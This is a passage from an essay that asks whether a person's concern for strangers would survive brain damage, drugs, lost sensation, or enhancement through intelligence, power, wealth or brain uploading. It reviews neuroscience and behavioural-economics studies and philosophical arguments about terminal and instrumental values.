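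Cases of brain damage can't show whether a patient's concern was terminal before the damage. Two men might stop giving to famine relief after similar strokes. One had wanted strangers to eat for their own sake, and the stroke damaged a part of his brain that this desire depended on. The other had wanted admiration, and the stroke left him indifferent to it. Their friends would see the same change in both. If both men had kept giving, their friends still couldn't tell whether their motives differed, since the second might still want to be admired.

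Stich's hedonistic mother had a motive that only a change in her feelings could expose. Such a change is most informative when the person's concern survives it. Suppose Mara takes a drug that stops the thought of a sick child from hurting her. If she gives as much as before for several years, that is evidence against one selfish explanation, namely that she was giving to relieve the hurt. If she gives less, that is only weak evidence for this explanation, because the hurt may instead have helped to sustain a terminal desire for children to be well.

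### Effort for a stranger after frontal damage

The patient whose case is most like Mara's is known as EVR. *Is damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex associated with impaired empathy?* (Scheffer, Reber and colleagues, 2026) describes him as a happily married father of two and a leader in his community before surgeons removed a large tumour, which left both his frontal lobes damaged. His personality changed profoundly and he lost his respect for social conventions. The damage included the *ventromedial prefrontal cortex*, an area at the bottom and inner side of the frontal lobes. Patients with damage there often keep their intelligence and memory.

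EVR is only one man, and a person can flout conventions and still care about people. Experiments with groups of patients come closer to measuring concern. In one that Scheffer and colleagues describe, participants overheard someone talking about a personal tragedy and then divided money with a partner. Most people offered more to a partner they believed was suffering, but patients with ventromedial damage did not. But players in these games keep whatever they don't give away, so a small offer could reflect a stronger desire for money rather than less concern for the partner.

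In *Human ventromedial prefrontal cortex is necessary for prosocial motivation*, Lockwood, Cutler and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem by having people help with effort instead of money. They tested 25 patients with ventromedial damage, 15 with damage elsewhere in the brain, and 40 healthy people of similar age. Most of the patients had suffered bleeding around the brain, and all the damage was at least two years old.

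Each participant first squeezed a handle as hard as possible, so that the researchers could adjust the task to their strength. On each of 150 trials, they then chose between resting for one credit and squeezing at 30 to 70 per cent of full strength for two to ten credits. Half the trials earned credits for the participant and half for a stranger, who supposedly would not know about the task. The participant had seen only the stranger's gloved hand, waving from the other side of a door. The participant and the stranger could each receive up to £5 for their credits. The stranger was working with the researchers, but no participant reported doubting that their choices affected another person.

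The patients with ventromedial damage earned about 27 per cent fewer credits for the stranger than the healthy participants did, and about 24 per cent fewer than the patients with damage elsewhere. They earned about as much for themselves as the other groups did, so general tiredness or apathy is a poor explanation of the difference.

Lockwood and colleagues also estimated how much effort reduced the value of a reward. In the model that best fitted people's choices, the value of an offer falls with the square of the effort:

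value = R − K × E²,

where R is the reward, E is the effort and K is a discount rate that can differ between oneself and a stranger. To take round numbers, suppose a squeeze earns the stranger 8 credits and takes an effort of 5. A person with a K of 0.15 values the offer at 4.25, which is more than the one credit for resting, so she squeezes. The patients' K for the stranger was about 2.2 times that of patients with damage elsewhere. With a K of 0.33, the same offer is worth −0.25, and she rests. Healthy people also had a higher K for the stranger than for themselves, so the damage seems to have widened a gap that most people already have.

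The patients sometimes chose to help but then didn't squeeze hard enough. When they chose to work, they succeeded about 95 per cent of the time for themselves but 87 per cent for the stranger. Healthy people succeeded about 97 per cent of the time for both. The evidence from squeezing is weaker than the evidence from choices, because the two groups of patients did not differ reliably in how much force they held back.

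The effect also depended on exactly where the damage was. Patients with damage on the inner surface, where the two halves of the brain face each other, tended to work less for the stranger and more for themselves. Among the 25 patients with ventromedial damage, those with damage further to the side tended to show the opposite pattern. They were compared with other ventromedial patients, so they may seem generous only because the others had lost more. The result therefore doesn't show that a brain injury can make someone kinder than before.

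The researchers did not preregister the study, and the experimenters knew which participants were patients. The map of inner and outer regions is also based on small numbers, and Lockwood and colleagues don't claim a sharp line between them. But 25 patients is a large group for such rare damage; most earlier studies had fewer than ten. The study is good evidence that this area affects how much effort people will make for someone else. If Mara's surgeons plan to operate nearby, she has reason to ask them exactly which tissue they expect to remove.

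### Choosing to feel for someone

A person might help less because she no longer wants to think about other people's feelings. Scheffer and colleagues tested this in 13 patients with ventromedial damage, 13 with damage elsewhere and 16 healthy people. On each of 40 trials, participants chose a card from one of two decks and then saw a photograph of a child refugee. They had to focus on what the child was feeling if they chose from one deck, and describe the child's appearance if they chose from the other.

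The ventromedial patients chose the first deck 47 per cent of the time, compared with 44 per cent for the other patients and 37 per cent for healthy people. The differences were not statistically significant. The researchers had expected the ventromedial patients to avoid that deck. In a second task, participants could judge either another person's reaction to a picture or their own, and all three groups chose the other person's about a third of the time.

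These groups were so small that the researchers could have missed a moderate difference. They also didn't check whether these patients had trouble empathising. But the result is compatible with Lockwood's, because choosing to think about a child's feelings is different from doing something for the child. Scheffer and colleagues suggest that the patients may be as willing as anyone to empathise, but lack the bodily reactions that would normally move them to help. After similar damage, Mara might still read the charity's letters and talk about them with feeling, but without sending any money.

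### When families say the person has gone

Frontotemporal dementia, a disease that gradually destroys the frontal and temporal lobes, can change how people treat those they have loved for decades. One form mainly affects behaviour, and people with it can lose concern for others while their memory is still fairly good.

Besides numbness, another possible reason is excessive positive emotion. A man who smiles while his wife is crying, for example, may be too cheerful to notice that anything is wrong. *Enhanced Positive Emotional Reactivity Undermines Empathy in Behavioral Variant Frontotemporal Dementia* (Hua, Sible and colleagues, 2018) notes that most patients become less sensitive to signs of negative emotion, but some become more sensitive to pleasant things. The researchers showed photographs of faces to 26 patients and 25 healthy people, recorded the participants' facial muscle activity,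 and asked them to identify the emotions. They concluded that excessive positive emotion can interfere with empathy.

Strohminger and Nichols (2015), in *Neurodegeneration and Identity*, asked relatives of people with one of three diseases how much the patient still seemed like the same person. The relatives reported the most change in frontotemporal dementia, less in Alzheimer's disease, and least in amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, which paralyses the body. Changes in moral character best explained why relatives felt the patient had become someone else, while memory loss had no measurable effect of its own.

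Families can compare the patient with the person they knew before the illness, which Lockwood and Scheffer could not do. But they can't see why that person was kind. A wife who says her husband isn't the man she married is in much the same position as the Russian's wife. She has good evidence that he has changed, but she may never have known whether he was kind for other people's sake or because he wanted them to like him.

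The disease also affects several abilities at once, so a patient who seems not to care may only have failed to recognise that someone needs help. To check, his family could tell him plainly that his daughter is unhappy and would like him to phone her. If he phones, he probably still cares and had missed the signs. If he understands but does nothing, he may have lost either his concern or the ability to act on it.

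Even with these doubts, dementia is important evidence because it can change people who had long seemed reliably kind. Most people would have said beforehand that they would always love their families. If brain disease can end concern for a spouse, it can presumably end concern for strangers too.

### Painkillers and concern

Unlike brain damage, painkillers can be randomly assigned, so researchers have used them to test the idea that people understand others' pain partly through the brain systems that produce their own.

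*Acetaminophen study yields new insights into neurobiological underpinnings of empathy* describes a double-blind trial in which students took either 1,000 milligrams of paracetamol (acetaminophen) or a placebo, then heard short blasts of loud noise. Those who took paracetamol found the noise less unpleasant and thought it would be less unpleasant for others. They also reported less personal distress and less empathic concern for other people hearing it. Mischkowski, Crocker and Way (2019) reported in *A Social Analgesic?* that the drug also reduces *positive empathy*, the sharing of other people's happiness.

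Paracetamol seems to reduce both distress and empathic concern, so it would be a poor tool for distinguishing egoism from altruism. If people helped less after taking it, a defender of egoism could attribute this to their having less distress to relieve, and Batson could attribute it to their having less concern for the other person. These trials also measured feelings, not whether people would give anything up to help.

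Hartmann, Forbes and colleagues (2022), in *Placebo Analgesia Reduces Costly Prosocial Helping to Lower Another Person's Pain*, did measure helping, but used an inert pill rather than a real drug. They told 45 people that the pill was a powerful painkiller, then gave them milder shocks so that it would seem to be working. These people later rated painful shocks as less painful than a control group of 45 did.

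Participants then made 75 choices about another person, who was supposedly going to receive six painful shocks each time. By squeezing a handle, they could spare that person between one and five of the shocks. Nobody actually received shocks in this task. The placebo group helped less often when their effort would prevent only one shock, but the groups did not differ reliably when it would prevent two or more. When people in the placebo group did help, they squeezed about 2 per cent less hard.

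The researchers had expected the pill to reduce empathy and thereby reduce helping. But the two groups did not differ significantly in how painful they thought the shocks were for the other person, or in how unpleasant they found it to watch. Across individuals, people who reported less pain from their own shocks also tended to report less discomfort at the other person's, and people who reported less discomfort helped less. Hartmann and colleagues interpret this as a sign that shared feeling explains the pill's effect on helping. This is possible, but the analysis was exploratory, and some people may give low ratings to all kinds of discomfort, with or without the pill.

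In *Placebo Analgesia Does Not Reduce Empathy for Naturalistic Depictions of Others' Pain*, an earlier and narrower study from the same laboratory, Hartmann, Riva and colleagues (2021) put a fake painkilling gel on the right hands of 45 people and showed them pictures of other people hurting their right or left hands. The gel made shocks to the participants' own right hands less painful, but it didn't reduce their empathy for injuries to right hands in particular, though it might have reduced empathy for injuries to both hands equally. Participants found the pictures less unpleasant than a separate group without the gel did, but that group rated them online while the study was being prepared, so the difference may have had nothing to do with the gel.

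If painkillers do reduce concern, we might expect frequent users to care less about others. Banwinkler, Rütgen and colleagues (2023), in *A pill as a quick solution*, surveyed 940 people, mainly young adults in Austria and Germany, and found almost no correlation between how often they took painkillers and how much empathy or willingness to help they reported. People who said they reached for a pill readily, even for minor problems, scored slightly lower on both empathic concern and helping (correlations of −0.12 and −0.16), but this attitude accounts for less than 3 per cent of the variation in either. The link may also reflect personality rather than an effect of the pills. The average respondent took a painkiller only about once a fortnight, so the survey is little help in predicting the effects of heavy use.

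Painkillers probably reduce some feelings for other people for a few hours, but there is little evidence that they do much to reduce helping. People who helped only to relieve their own distress should help less when a drug dulls it, so this may support Mara's case. But Hartmann's experiment is a weak test of that idea, because the placebo didn't clearly reduce distress at another person's pain. A better experiment would use a drug that reliably reduces such distress, and then test whether people will still make a large sacrifice.

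### People who have never felt pain

A few people are born unable to feel pain. Studying them can help show whether concern for someone in pain requires a memory of one's own pain. Danziger and colleagues (2006) tested twelve of them in *Is Pain the Price of Empathy?* The patients were about as good as other people at judging pain from facial expressions. But when they watched videos of accidents in which the victim's face and voice showed no sign of pain, they rated the pain lower and found the videos less disturbing than other people did.

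In 2009, Danziger's team scanned the brains of such patients while they observed other people's pain. According to *Walking a fine line*, a review of empathy in physicians, the anterior insula and part of the cingulate cortex, which respond to others' pain in most people, also responded in the patients. Patients who scored higher on an emotional empathy questionnaire had more activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex. *Pain suffering and the self* adds that people with this condition feel distress when they see images of bodily damage.

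So a person can respond to others' pain without ever having felt her own, though it is less clear how. *Hypnotic analgesia reduces brain responses to pain seen in others* suggests that these patients may work out what others feel by imagining their point of view. It may also be that the shared brain regions respond to anything important, not only to pain. If the patients do rely on imagination, and if that depends on the ventromedial cortex, someone who lost both the ability to feel pain and the use of that area might have neither route to concern for others.

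Mara can't assume that she would be like Danziger's patients if she stopped feeling pain as an adult. They have had their whole lives to learn other ways of recognising suffering, and their brains may have developed differently. Similarly, someone who has just lost her sight may struggle to get around places that someone blind from birth finds easy. At first, Mara might not notice that people were in pain unless they told her. But if she still wanted to help, she could correct this much as she would any other mistake about people's needs.

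### Losing feeling in the body

Spinal injuries take away many bodily sensations but usually leave the brain unharmed. Some theories of emotion hold that people feel afraid or angry partly because they sense changes such as a racing heart. If so, patients who can no longer feel much of their bodies might have weaker emotions and respond less to other people's emotions.

*Contribution of Interoceptive Information to Emotional Processing* (Lucci, Sablone and Nista, 2016) discusses an experiment by Pistoia and colleagues that gives some support for this. People with complete spinal injuries had difficulty judging their own emotional reactions to frightening and angry scenes, but they were as good as anyone else at recognising emotions in faces.

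Two studies of empathy after spinal cord injury had conflicting results. Guadagni, Sarà and colleagues (2019), in *Cognitive and Emotional Empathy in Individuals with Spinal Cord Injury*, compared 20 patients with 20 healthy people and found no significant difference in how strongly the two groups responded to people in photographs. On a questionnaire, the patients reported taking other people's perspectives more often than the healthy people did. Galli, Sebastianelli and colleagues (2025), in *Chronic Pain Modulates Empathic Responses in People with Spinal Cord Injury*, gave the same questionnaire to 15 patients and 15 healthy people, and the patients scored lower on both perspective-taking and empathic concern.

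Chronic pain may explain the difference. All of Galli's patients had it, and those who found it most unpleasant reported the least empathic concern. Constant pain may leave a person little attention for anyone else, whether or not she has lost sensation. Guadagni and colleagues did not take pain into account, so it is unclear whether their patients had less of it. In their study, the severity of the injury was unrelated to empathy, which also counts against lost sensation as the main cause. But patients who had been injured longer tended to respond less strongly to some of the photographs. This might be a slow effect of lost sensation, or of years of illness and isolation. With so few patients in either study, chance could also explain much of the disagreement.

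People with locked-in syndrome are an even more extreme case, since they are conscious but almost completely paralysed, and many can communicate only by moving their eyes. Research on them has focused on their own well-being rather than their concern for others. Yoshiki, Morimoto and Urayama (2023), in *Understanding the Psychological Well-being of Patients With Locked-in Syndrome*, report that these patients tend to have a better quality of life than their carers and relatives assume. *Ethics of neuroimaging after serious brain injury* cites a study in which most of the patients said they were happy.

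These findings show that healthy people are bad at imagining what near-total paralysis does to a mind. They don't show that concern for others survives it, because a person can be happy without caring about anyone else. Strohminger and Nichols's survey of patients' relatives is slightly better evidence, since those caring for people with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis reported the least change in who the patient was. But all these patients still have a living brain in a living body, and their hearts still beat faster when they are frightened, whereas an upload might have no body at all.

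### From a squeezed handle to a monthly donation

The evidence that concern for others depends on parts of the frontal lobes is much stronger than evidence that it depends on feeling pain or having sensation in most of the body. Patients with frontal damage made less effort for a stranger, and families of people with dementia notice a similar loss of concern. People who have never felt pain can still respond to other people's pain, and spinal injury has no consistent effect on empathy.

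It is harder to say what choices about a few credits for a stranger imply about a concern for humanity that has lasted fifteen years. Lockwood's participants had to decide on every trial whether to make an effort, but Mara decided years ago to give £300 a month, and her bank makes the payments. It would therefore be a mistake to predict that ventromedial damage would cut her giving by 24 per cent. Momentary feeling may also matter less for people like her, since the kidney donors and other extraordinary altruists did not report more empathy than controls.

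On the other hand, the automatic payment could hide a real loss. If the charity closed, she would face a choice like the one in Lockwood's experiment, between resting and making an effort for someone she will never meet. She might mean to look for a new charity and never do it. Such small failures could end her giving, even if she still sincerely said that she cared about the children.

Mara has an advantage over most of the patients in these studies, because she knows about her surgery in advance. For six months beforehand, she could spend one evening a month looking for good uses for her donation and another on a project that benefits only herself, such as planning a holiday. Her friend should record how long she works at each, because Mara might not notice a change herself. They could repeat this after she recovers. If she does less of both, she is probably tired or apathetic. If she works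 as long as ever on planning her holiday but gives up on the donation after ten minutes, she has probably lost some of her concern for strangers, whatever she says about it.

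## Evidence from greater intelligence, power and wealth

Unlike surgery and disease, which take abilities away, augmentation would add them. If engineers made Mara far more intelligent than anyone else, she would have more power over other people and need them less. Nobody has yet gone through such a change, so the nearest evidence comes from people who are already more intelligent, powerful or wealthy than those around them.

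Intelligence, power and wealth each remove a different selfish reason for being kind. Suppose a landlord treats his tenants well only for his own sake. If he is clever, he may realise that a tenant who is about to emigrate can never return a favour or damage his reputation. If he is powerful, he needn't fear what any tenant might do to him. If he is rich, he can buy the help that a poorer man would have to ask his neighbours for. We would expect each advantage to make him less kind, but it shouldn't have that effect on a landlord who wants his tenants to do well for their own sake.

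### Intelligence and giving

Nearly all young men in Sweden used to take an intelligence test when they enlisted for military service. *An inquiry into the relationship between intelligence and prosocial behavior* (Elinder and Erixson, 2023) matched the scores of more than 1.2 million men with later tax records, which showed who had given at least 200 kronor (about $20) to a major charity between 2012 and 2015. For each additional standard deviation of intelligence (about 15 IQ points), men were 7.1 percentage points more likely to have given, a relative increase of 41 per cent. Men with the top score were more than five times as likely to have given as men with the lowest.

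Intelligent men may give more because they had generous parents, so Elinder and Erixson compared 5,890 pairs of male twins. Within pairs, a twin who was one standard deviation more intelligent was 4.7 percentage points, or 26 per cent, more likely to give. Adjusting for income, education, marriage and children hardly changed this, so intelligent men don't seem to give more just because they earn more. But many of the twins were presumably not identical, so genetic differences could have affected both their intelligence and their generosity, as could something that happened to only one twin, such as an illness.

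The link is also weaker than it looks from these percentages. About 17 per cent of the men gave, so 7.1 points per standard deviation is equivalent to a correlation of about 0.19, and intelligence accounts for less than 4 per cent of the variation in who gave. Erceg, Greenberg and Cobeta (2024) found a correlation of only 0.01 between IQ and the amount that 662 people said they had given to charity in the past year. Their data were self-reported and covered amounts rather than whether people gave, but a sample that large would probably have revealed a link as strong as the Swedish one.

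All these figures compare different people, but Mara wants to know what would happen if one person's intelligence changed. *Why are the oldest old less generous?* (Wiepking and James, 2012) used surveys that followed Americans over 50 and tested how many of ten words they could remember after about five minutes. People whose average score was one word higher than others' were 16 per cent more likely to live in a household that gave at least $500 a year. But when someone remembered one word fewer than their own average, they were only 4 per cent less likely to live in a household that gave that much.

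Part of this gap may arise because one memory test is less reliable than a person's average over several. Even so, Mara shouldn't use differences between people to predict how she would change. The study also followed people whose memories were getting worse, and Wiepking and James could not check whether relatives had taken over some of the participants' finances.

### When cooperation pays

Clever people might give more because they understand strangers' needs better, but Elinder and Erixson note that clever people may also see more clearly how they benefit from helping others. Economists can partly separate these motives with the *prisoner's dilemma*, a game in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each player gets more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both get more if both cooperate than if both defect.

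In *Intelligence, Personality and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2016) had university students play this game many times for money. Two cooperators got 48 points each, and two defectors got 25 each. If only one defected, the defector got 50 and the other got 12. After each round there was a 75 per cent chance that the same pair would play again. Without telling the students, the researchers had grouped them by whether they scored higher or lower on a reasoning test. Both groups cooperated at similar rates at first, but the rate eventually reached 80 to 90 per cent in the high-scoring group and stayed at about 40 per cent in the other.

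A completely selfish player could have behaved like the high scorers. Suppose her partner will cooperate until she defects, and then defect for the rest of the game. If she always cooperates, she can expect 48 / (1 − 0.75) = 192 points. If she always defects, she can expect 125, with 50 from the first round and 75 from the rest. If her partner always defects, she loses only 13 points by cooperating in the first round and defecting from then on. So she can expect to score more by starting with cooperation if she thinks there is more than about a 16 per cent chance that her partner will cooperate until she defects.

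If the chance of another round is only 50 per cent, the figure rises from 16 to 38 per cent. When the researchers tried this version, cooperation was low among high scorers too, except in one session. In a questionnaire, high scorers were no more likely than low scorers to say they cooperated because it was right or because it made them feel nice. Much of the original gap arose because low scorers more often ended a profitable partnership to gain two points.

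When two people play a prisoner's dilemma only once, cooperating can't bring any later reward. Kanazawa and Fontaine, in *Intelligent People Defect More in a One-Shot Prisoner's Dilemma Game*, found that more intelligent players cooperated less in such games. *Individual Characteristics vs. Experience* reports that people who reasoned better cooperated less in one-off games but more in their first repeated game. We would expect this if intelligence mainly helps people see what benefits them.

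However, Elinder and Erixson also cite experiments in which people simply divided money with a stranger. Cleverer people gave less in some of these, more in others, and the same as everyone else in the rest. Corgnet, Espín and Hernán-González (2015), in *The cognitive basis of social behavior*, found that more reflective people were more likely to help others when it cost them little or nothing. A very capable person could do a great deal of good while giving up little, so even a weak concern for others might matter if she kept it.

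The selfish reasons for cooperating might weaken if Mara became far more intelligent than everyone else. Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues found in *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* that cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma fell when players knew about each other's intelligence, because the more intelligent players had less trust in less able partners. All of an enhanced Mara's partners would be less able than her, so she would be unwise to rely on the benefits of cooperation to keep her kind to others.

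### Reasoning without concern

People with psychopathic traits are callous, feel little guilt and readily use others. A meta-analysis by O'Boyle and colleagues (2013) found almost no relation between these traits and general intelligence. Cima, Tonnaer and Hauser (2010), in *Psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care*, gave moral dilemmas to psychopathic offenders, other offenders and healthy people, and all three groups judged them in much the same way. But in several experiments described in *Take the Money and Run*, people with more psychopathic traits cooperated less.

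So a person can reason well, and know what most people consider right, without caring much about anyone else. If the engineers accidentally removed Mara's concern for strangers, her greater intelligence might not bring it back. But psychopathic people haven't usually reasoned their way out of caring. Many were callous as children, so they are poor evidence that a caring person would stop caring if she became more intelligent.

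### Whether reasoning widens concern

Peter Singer argues in *The Expanding Circle* (1981) that reasoning tends to make people care about more and more others. He begins with someone who has to justify his conduct to his group. If a villager takes more than his share of the grain, the others won't accept "because it's me" as a reason. He has to give a reason that would apply equally to anyone in his position, and so he accepts that his own interests don't count for more just because they are his. The same reasoning implies that his village's interests don't count for more than those of other villages or countries just because it is his village, and Singer thinks it extends to every creature that can suffer. He compares reasoning to an escalator because it may take people further than they meant to go.

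Hume argued in *A Treatise of Human Nature* that reason can't move anyone to act without a desire. On his view, a man who would rather see the world destroyed than have his finger scratched has not made a mistake in reasoning. A follower of Hume can say that Singer's villager gives impartial reasons only because he wants something from his neighbours. The villager needn't believe those reasons, and he has no need to persuade foreigners who can't affect him. This objection is especially serious for augmentation, because an enhanced Mara might not need to justify herself to anybody.

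Singer can answer that people also dislike being inconsistent. But that dislike is another desire, and a person can satisfy it without caring about more people. A man who says he helps his children because they are his is not being inconsistent. In later work with Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek, Singer argued that people can recognise directly, through reason, that one person's good matters no more than another's. If so, a cleverer Mara might be more likely to recognise this but might still not act on it, as the offenders in Cima's study did not act on their moral judgements.

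In *Is intelligence at the root of cooperation?*, Collins quotes a passage arguing that intelligence is a means to an end and probably helps people defect more than it helps them cooperate, because defection takes trickery. Collins replies by citing Garett Jones's research on repeated prisoner's dilemmas. According to *Mindfulness may be associated with less prosocial engagement among high intelligence individuals*, that research found more cooperation at colleges whose students had higher entrance-test scores. But, as in Proto's experiment, the students may have cooperated for selfish reasons.

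Hume seems right that reasoning needs some desire to start from, but it can still extend a concern a person already has. If Mara wants children to be spared pain, and learns that a disease hurts children abroad as much as it would children nearby, she has the same reason to care about both. If she had cared about no one, learning this would have given her no reason to help.

An experiment in 2020 showed that an argument can at least change what people give. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman held a contest for the argument that best persuaded strangers to give to charity. They told online participants they had a 10 per cent chance of winning $10, and asked how much of it they would donate if they won. People who read an unrelated passage pledged an average of $2.58, compared with $3.98 for people who read the winning argument, by Singer and Matthew Lindauer.

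The true effect is probably somewhat smaller, because the researchers tested twenty arguments and the best one likely came first partly through luck. That argument also described a painful disease that blinds people in poor countries, so it may have worked partly by arousing pity. In later experiments by Schwitzgebel, McVey and May, gifts rose by about a dollar when people read a story about a child whom donors had helped. The evidence that arguments worked without a story was much weaker. These results fit Hume's view well, because readers who already wanted children to be spared blindness only needed to learn how to help.

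### Power and other people's suffering

A powerful person can often ignore others without being worse off. In *Power, distress, and compassion* (Van Kleef et al., 2008), pairs of students who didn't know each other talked about experiences that had caused them great suffering. Listeners who generally felt more powerful reported less distress and less compassion. But power may not have caused the difference, since people who are less easily moved by others may be more likely to feel powerful.

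Galinsky and colleagues (2006), in *Power and perspectives not taken*, tried to vary power by asking some students to recall having power over someone and others to recall someone having power over them. They then asked everyone to draw a capital E on their own forehead. Of those who had recalled having power, 33 per cent drew it so that it looked right to themselves but backwards to anyone facing them, compared with 12 per cent of the others. This suggests that power makes people less likely to consider another person's point of view. It doesn't show that they care less, because someone who doesn't consider how a letter looks to others may still want to help them.

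Both studies were small, and some other ways of making people feel powerful have a poor replication record. Following a well-known earlier experiment, Ranehill and colleagues (2015) had 200 people adopt either expansive or closed postures. The expansive postures made people say they felt more powerful but did not change their hormone levels or their willingness to take risks. Schaerer and colleagues (2018) note that most experiments on power compare people who feel powerful with people who feel powerless, without a neutral group. So the difference in Galinsky's experiment could have arisen because students who remembered being at someone's mercy paid more attention than usual to how others saw them.

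Other experiments suggest that power makes people act more on aims they already have. Chen, Lee-Chai and Bargh (2001) seated some students in a professor's chair and others in a visitor's chair, and let each student divide tasks between themselves and someone who was late. In the professor's chair, students who usually attended to other people's needs took on more of the work, and students who usually expected a return for their favours left more of it to the other person.

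DeCelles and colleagues (2012) asked students to write about a time when they had power or about an ordinary day. Each student could then take up to ten points from a shared pool. Taking more points improved a student's chance of a prize, but everyone would lose if the group took too many. Students who had written about an ordinary day took about 6.5 points. Among those who had written about power, students who said being moral was central to who they were took about 5.5, and those who said it mattered less took about 7.5.

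If power amplifies people's existing aims, what Mara wants before the change matters more than how much power she gets. That would be reassuring if her concern for humanity is terminal. But these experiments were small, and sitting in a professor's chair for a few minutes is very different from being able to ignore everybody for years. Someone who takes fewer points may also be protecting her idea of herself as a good person, in which case other people's welfare is not her terminal aim.

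### Wealth and independence

Rich people can pay for childcare or a taxi to hospital, while poor people more often depend on friends and relatives. In *Having less, giving more*, Piff and colleagues (2010) found in four studies that lower-class people were more generous, charitable, trusting and helpful than upper-class people. The researchers attributed the difference to greater compassion and a stronger commitment to equality. *Helping People in Times of Need Cultivates Empathy Over Time* (2026) tests another explanation, that poorer people face more difficulties, help others so that they will have support later, and develop empathy as a result. Their empathy would then be another example of a concern that began as a means. If wealth removed the need for support, people might keep the empathy they already had but have less reason to develop more.

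However, the claim that richer people are less generous has not held up well. Stamos and colleagues (2020) did not find the difference in two preregistered replications of Piff's work. In large representative samples, higher-class people were more likely to give to charity and gave a larger share of their family's income.

A large meta-analysis, *Social class and prosociality* (2025), compares two theories. One predicts that lower-class people help more because they have to manage more risks, and the other that higher-class people help more because they have more resources. According to PsyPost's *Wealthier people are slightly more prosocial according to large meta analysis*, the results slightly favour the second. The correlation between class and helping was 0.079 when helping required a real commitment of time or resources and 0.039 when people only stated an intention. It was 0.065 in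 public and 0.016 in private.

Reputation may therefore explain some of the extra generosity of richer people. But the rich helped no less than the poor in private, which is evidence against the idea that people stop being kind when they no longer need others.

People who help more may simply find it easier to help. Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Stoop (2017) deliberately misdelivered envelopes, some containing money, to rich and poor homes in a Dutch city. The rich returned more of them, but the two groups seemed to care equally about others once the researchers accounted for the pressures of poverty and the greater value of the money to poor households. Similarly, if Mara became richer, she might give more money to strangers even if she cared about them less, because each pound would matter less to her.

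### From human differences to an enhanced mind

These differences between people are tiny compared with the change Mara faces. The top category in the Swedish study was an IQ above 126. If the chance of giving kept rising by 7.1 percentage points for every 15 points of IQ, it would pass 100 per cent at an IQ of about 275. The trend must therefore level off or reverse somewhere, and the data don't show where. Also, no one in these studies has had to care about people who seemed as simple as insects to them.

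Even the richest and most powerful people need others. A billionaire can do without her neighbours' goodwill, but she needs farmers, surgeons and people to spend time with. A landowner may treat his village well partly because he fears a revolt. We therefore can't learn from such cases whether people would stay kind if they had no selfish reason to.

A more informative study would follow people whose position changes by chance, such as lottery winners, and compare what they give before and after the win. It should count private gifts to people who can never repay them, and measure the comfort and time the winners give up as well as the money. If winners kept making similar sacrifices for years, that would be evidence that a concern can survive greater independence. If they kept giving in public but stopped in private, that would suggest that many had mainly wanted approval. A fall in both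 would be harder to interpret, since a terminal concern can also fade when someone makes new friends who care only about luxury.

Mara can look for smaller versions of this in her own life. Suppose she becomes head of her department. She gives a tenth of her salary, so her donations will rise automatically and she will learn little from the increase. She would learn more from how she treats a cleaner whose good opinion can no longer affect her, or a former colleague who asks for help and can offer nothing in return. If she was patient with both before the promotion and now ignores their messages, she has some reason to worry about what she would do with much greater power.

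## Judging uploads and enhanced minds

People in online discussions of brain uploads disagree about whether an altruist would remain one after uploading, partly because they imagine different changes. An uploaded Mara might run on new hardware, lose her body, live at a different speed, keep different company, and become far more intelligent. Any of these could happen without the others. For example, engineers could give the upload a simulated body in a simulated copy of her kitchen, with no new abilities.

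### The first minute

The simplest argument for optimism is that a faithful upload of an altruist would start out as an altruist. If, just before the scan, Mara wants strangers' children to live, and the copy processes information exactly as her brain did, then the copy wants them to live too. Later experiences might change the copy, but the same experiences would have changed the original Mara in the same way.

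Yudkowsky, in *Changing Emotions*, likewise calls uploading an "informationally trivial" change. He notes that when a person shuts her eyes to sneeze, billions of neurons in her visual cortex change their activity, yet she is still the same person. The amount of physical change is therefore a poor guide to how much the person has changed.

The argument seems sound, but it covers only the change in what the mind runs on (its substrate). If engineers rewrite part of the program to make Mara more intelligent, it is no longer a faithful copy. If they leave out her body or give her new companions, the copy may be faithful, but it has experiences that the original Mara never had. Knowing that the original would have reacted in the same way doesn't help much, because nobody knows how she would have reacted.

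An upload's altruism in its first minute isn't evidence that the altruism is terminal. Suppose Mara cares about humanity only because she needs farmers and nurses. Her upload would start with the same concern and the same belief that she needs them. The concern would fade only after she realised that she no longer eats or falls ill.

A pessimist can therefore accept the argument and still ask about the 999,999th minute. Mara would reach it after nearly two years of experience, but that would take less than 17 hours by an ordinary clock if she ran a thousand times faster than a brain. She might make protecting her values her first task, as Gandhi would by refusing the pill, but she would have to do it with a brain that nobody designed to be easy to understand or repair.

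### Whether the copy would be faithful

Uploads of people were still hypothetical in 2026. *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, by the blogger tsvibt, describes the plan as working out how neurons function, scanning a brain and simulating it. Researchers have some understanding of the processes in a neuron that take less than a second, but know little about those that take more than five seconds, and thinking requires both. Most people working on brain emulation have too many other problems to study the slow processes, and testing the whole system would be extremely expensive.

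A copy that reproduced only Mara's fast processes accurately might talk like her for a minute and then fail unpredictably. Her concern for strangers has lasted fifteen years, so it presumably depends on slow processes too.

According to tsvibt, values are much more likely to drift in brain emulation than in other ways of raising intelligence, which start with a working human brain and modify it. The structures beneath the cortex strongly influence what people value, and they would be harder to model accurately because they vary more than the cortex does. Engineers would also copy what they could and fill in the rest with whatever seemed to work. These are informed guesses, and the table comparing the methods in tsvibt's overview uses numbers that are openly made up.

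The point about filling in details is persuasive, though. Engineers would probably check whether the upload could recognise her sister, do arithmetic and hold a conversation. She could pass all these checks and still be unmoved by a crying child, since patients with frontal damage often keep their intelligence and memory. If the engineers got her emotional responses wrong, she might lack concern for strangers from the start, and the first-minute argument would not apply to her.

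### Outgrowing the toy blocks

One sceptic about uploading argues that even a faithful upload, once it has had time to explore, might outgrow humanity as he outgrew his alphabet blocks, unless its altruism was a terminal value to begin with. He loved the blocks as a small child but ignores them now because he can picture every interesting arrangement in his head.

If the child wanted the blocks for the arrangements he could make with them, they were a means, and he lost interest when he found a better means. An upload who valued people only for their conversation might likewise lose interest in them once she could imagine better conversations. But someone who wants sick children to recover can't substitute imagined children for them, because imagining a recovery doesn't cure a real child.

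However, the child may have loved the blocks for their own sake and then stopped, like the boy who lost interest in a band. The example therefore shows one way an upload could lose an instrumental concern, but does not show that it would keep a terminal one.

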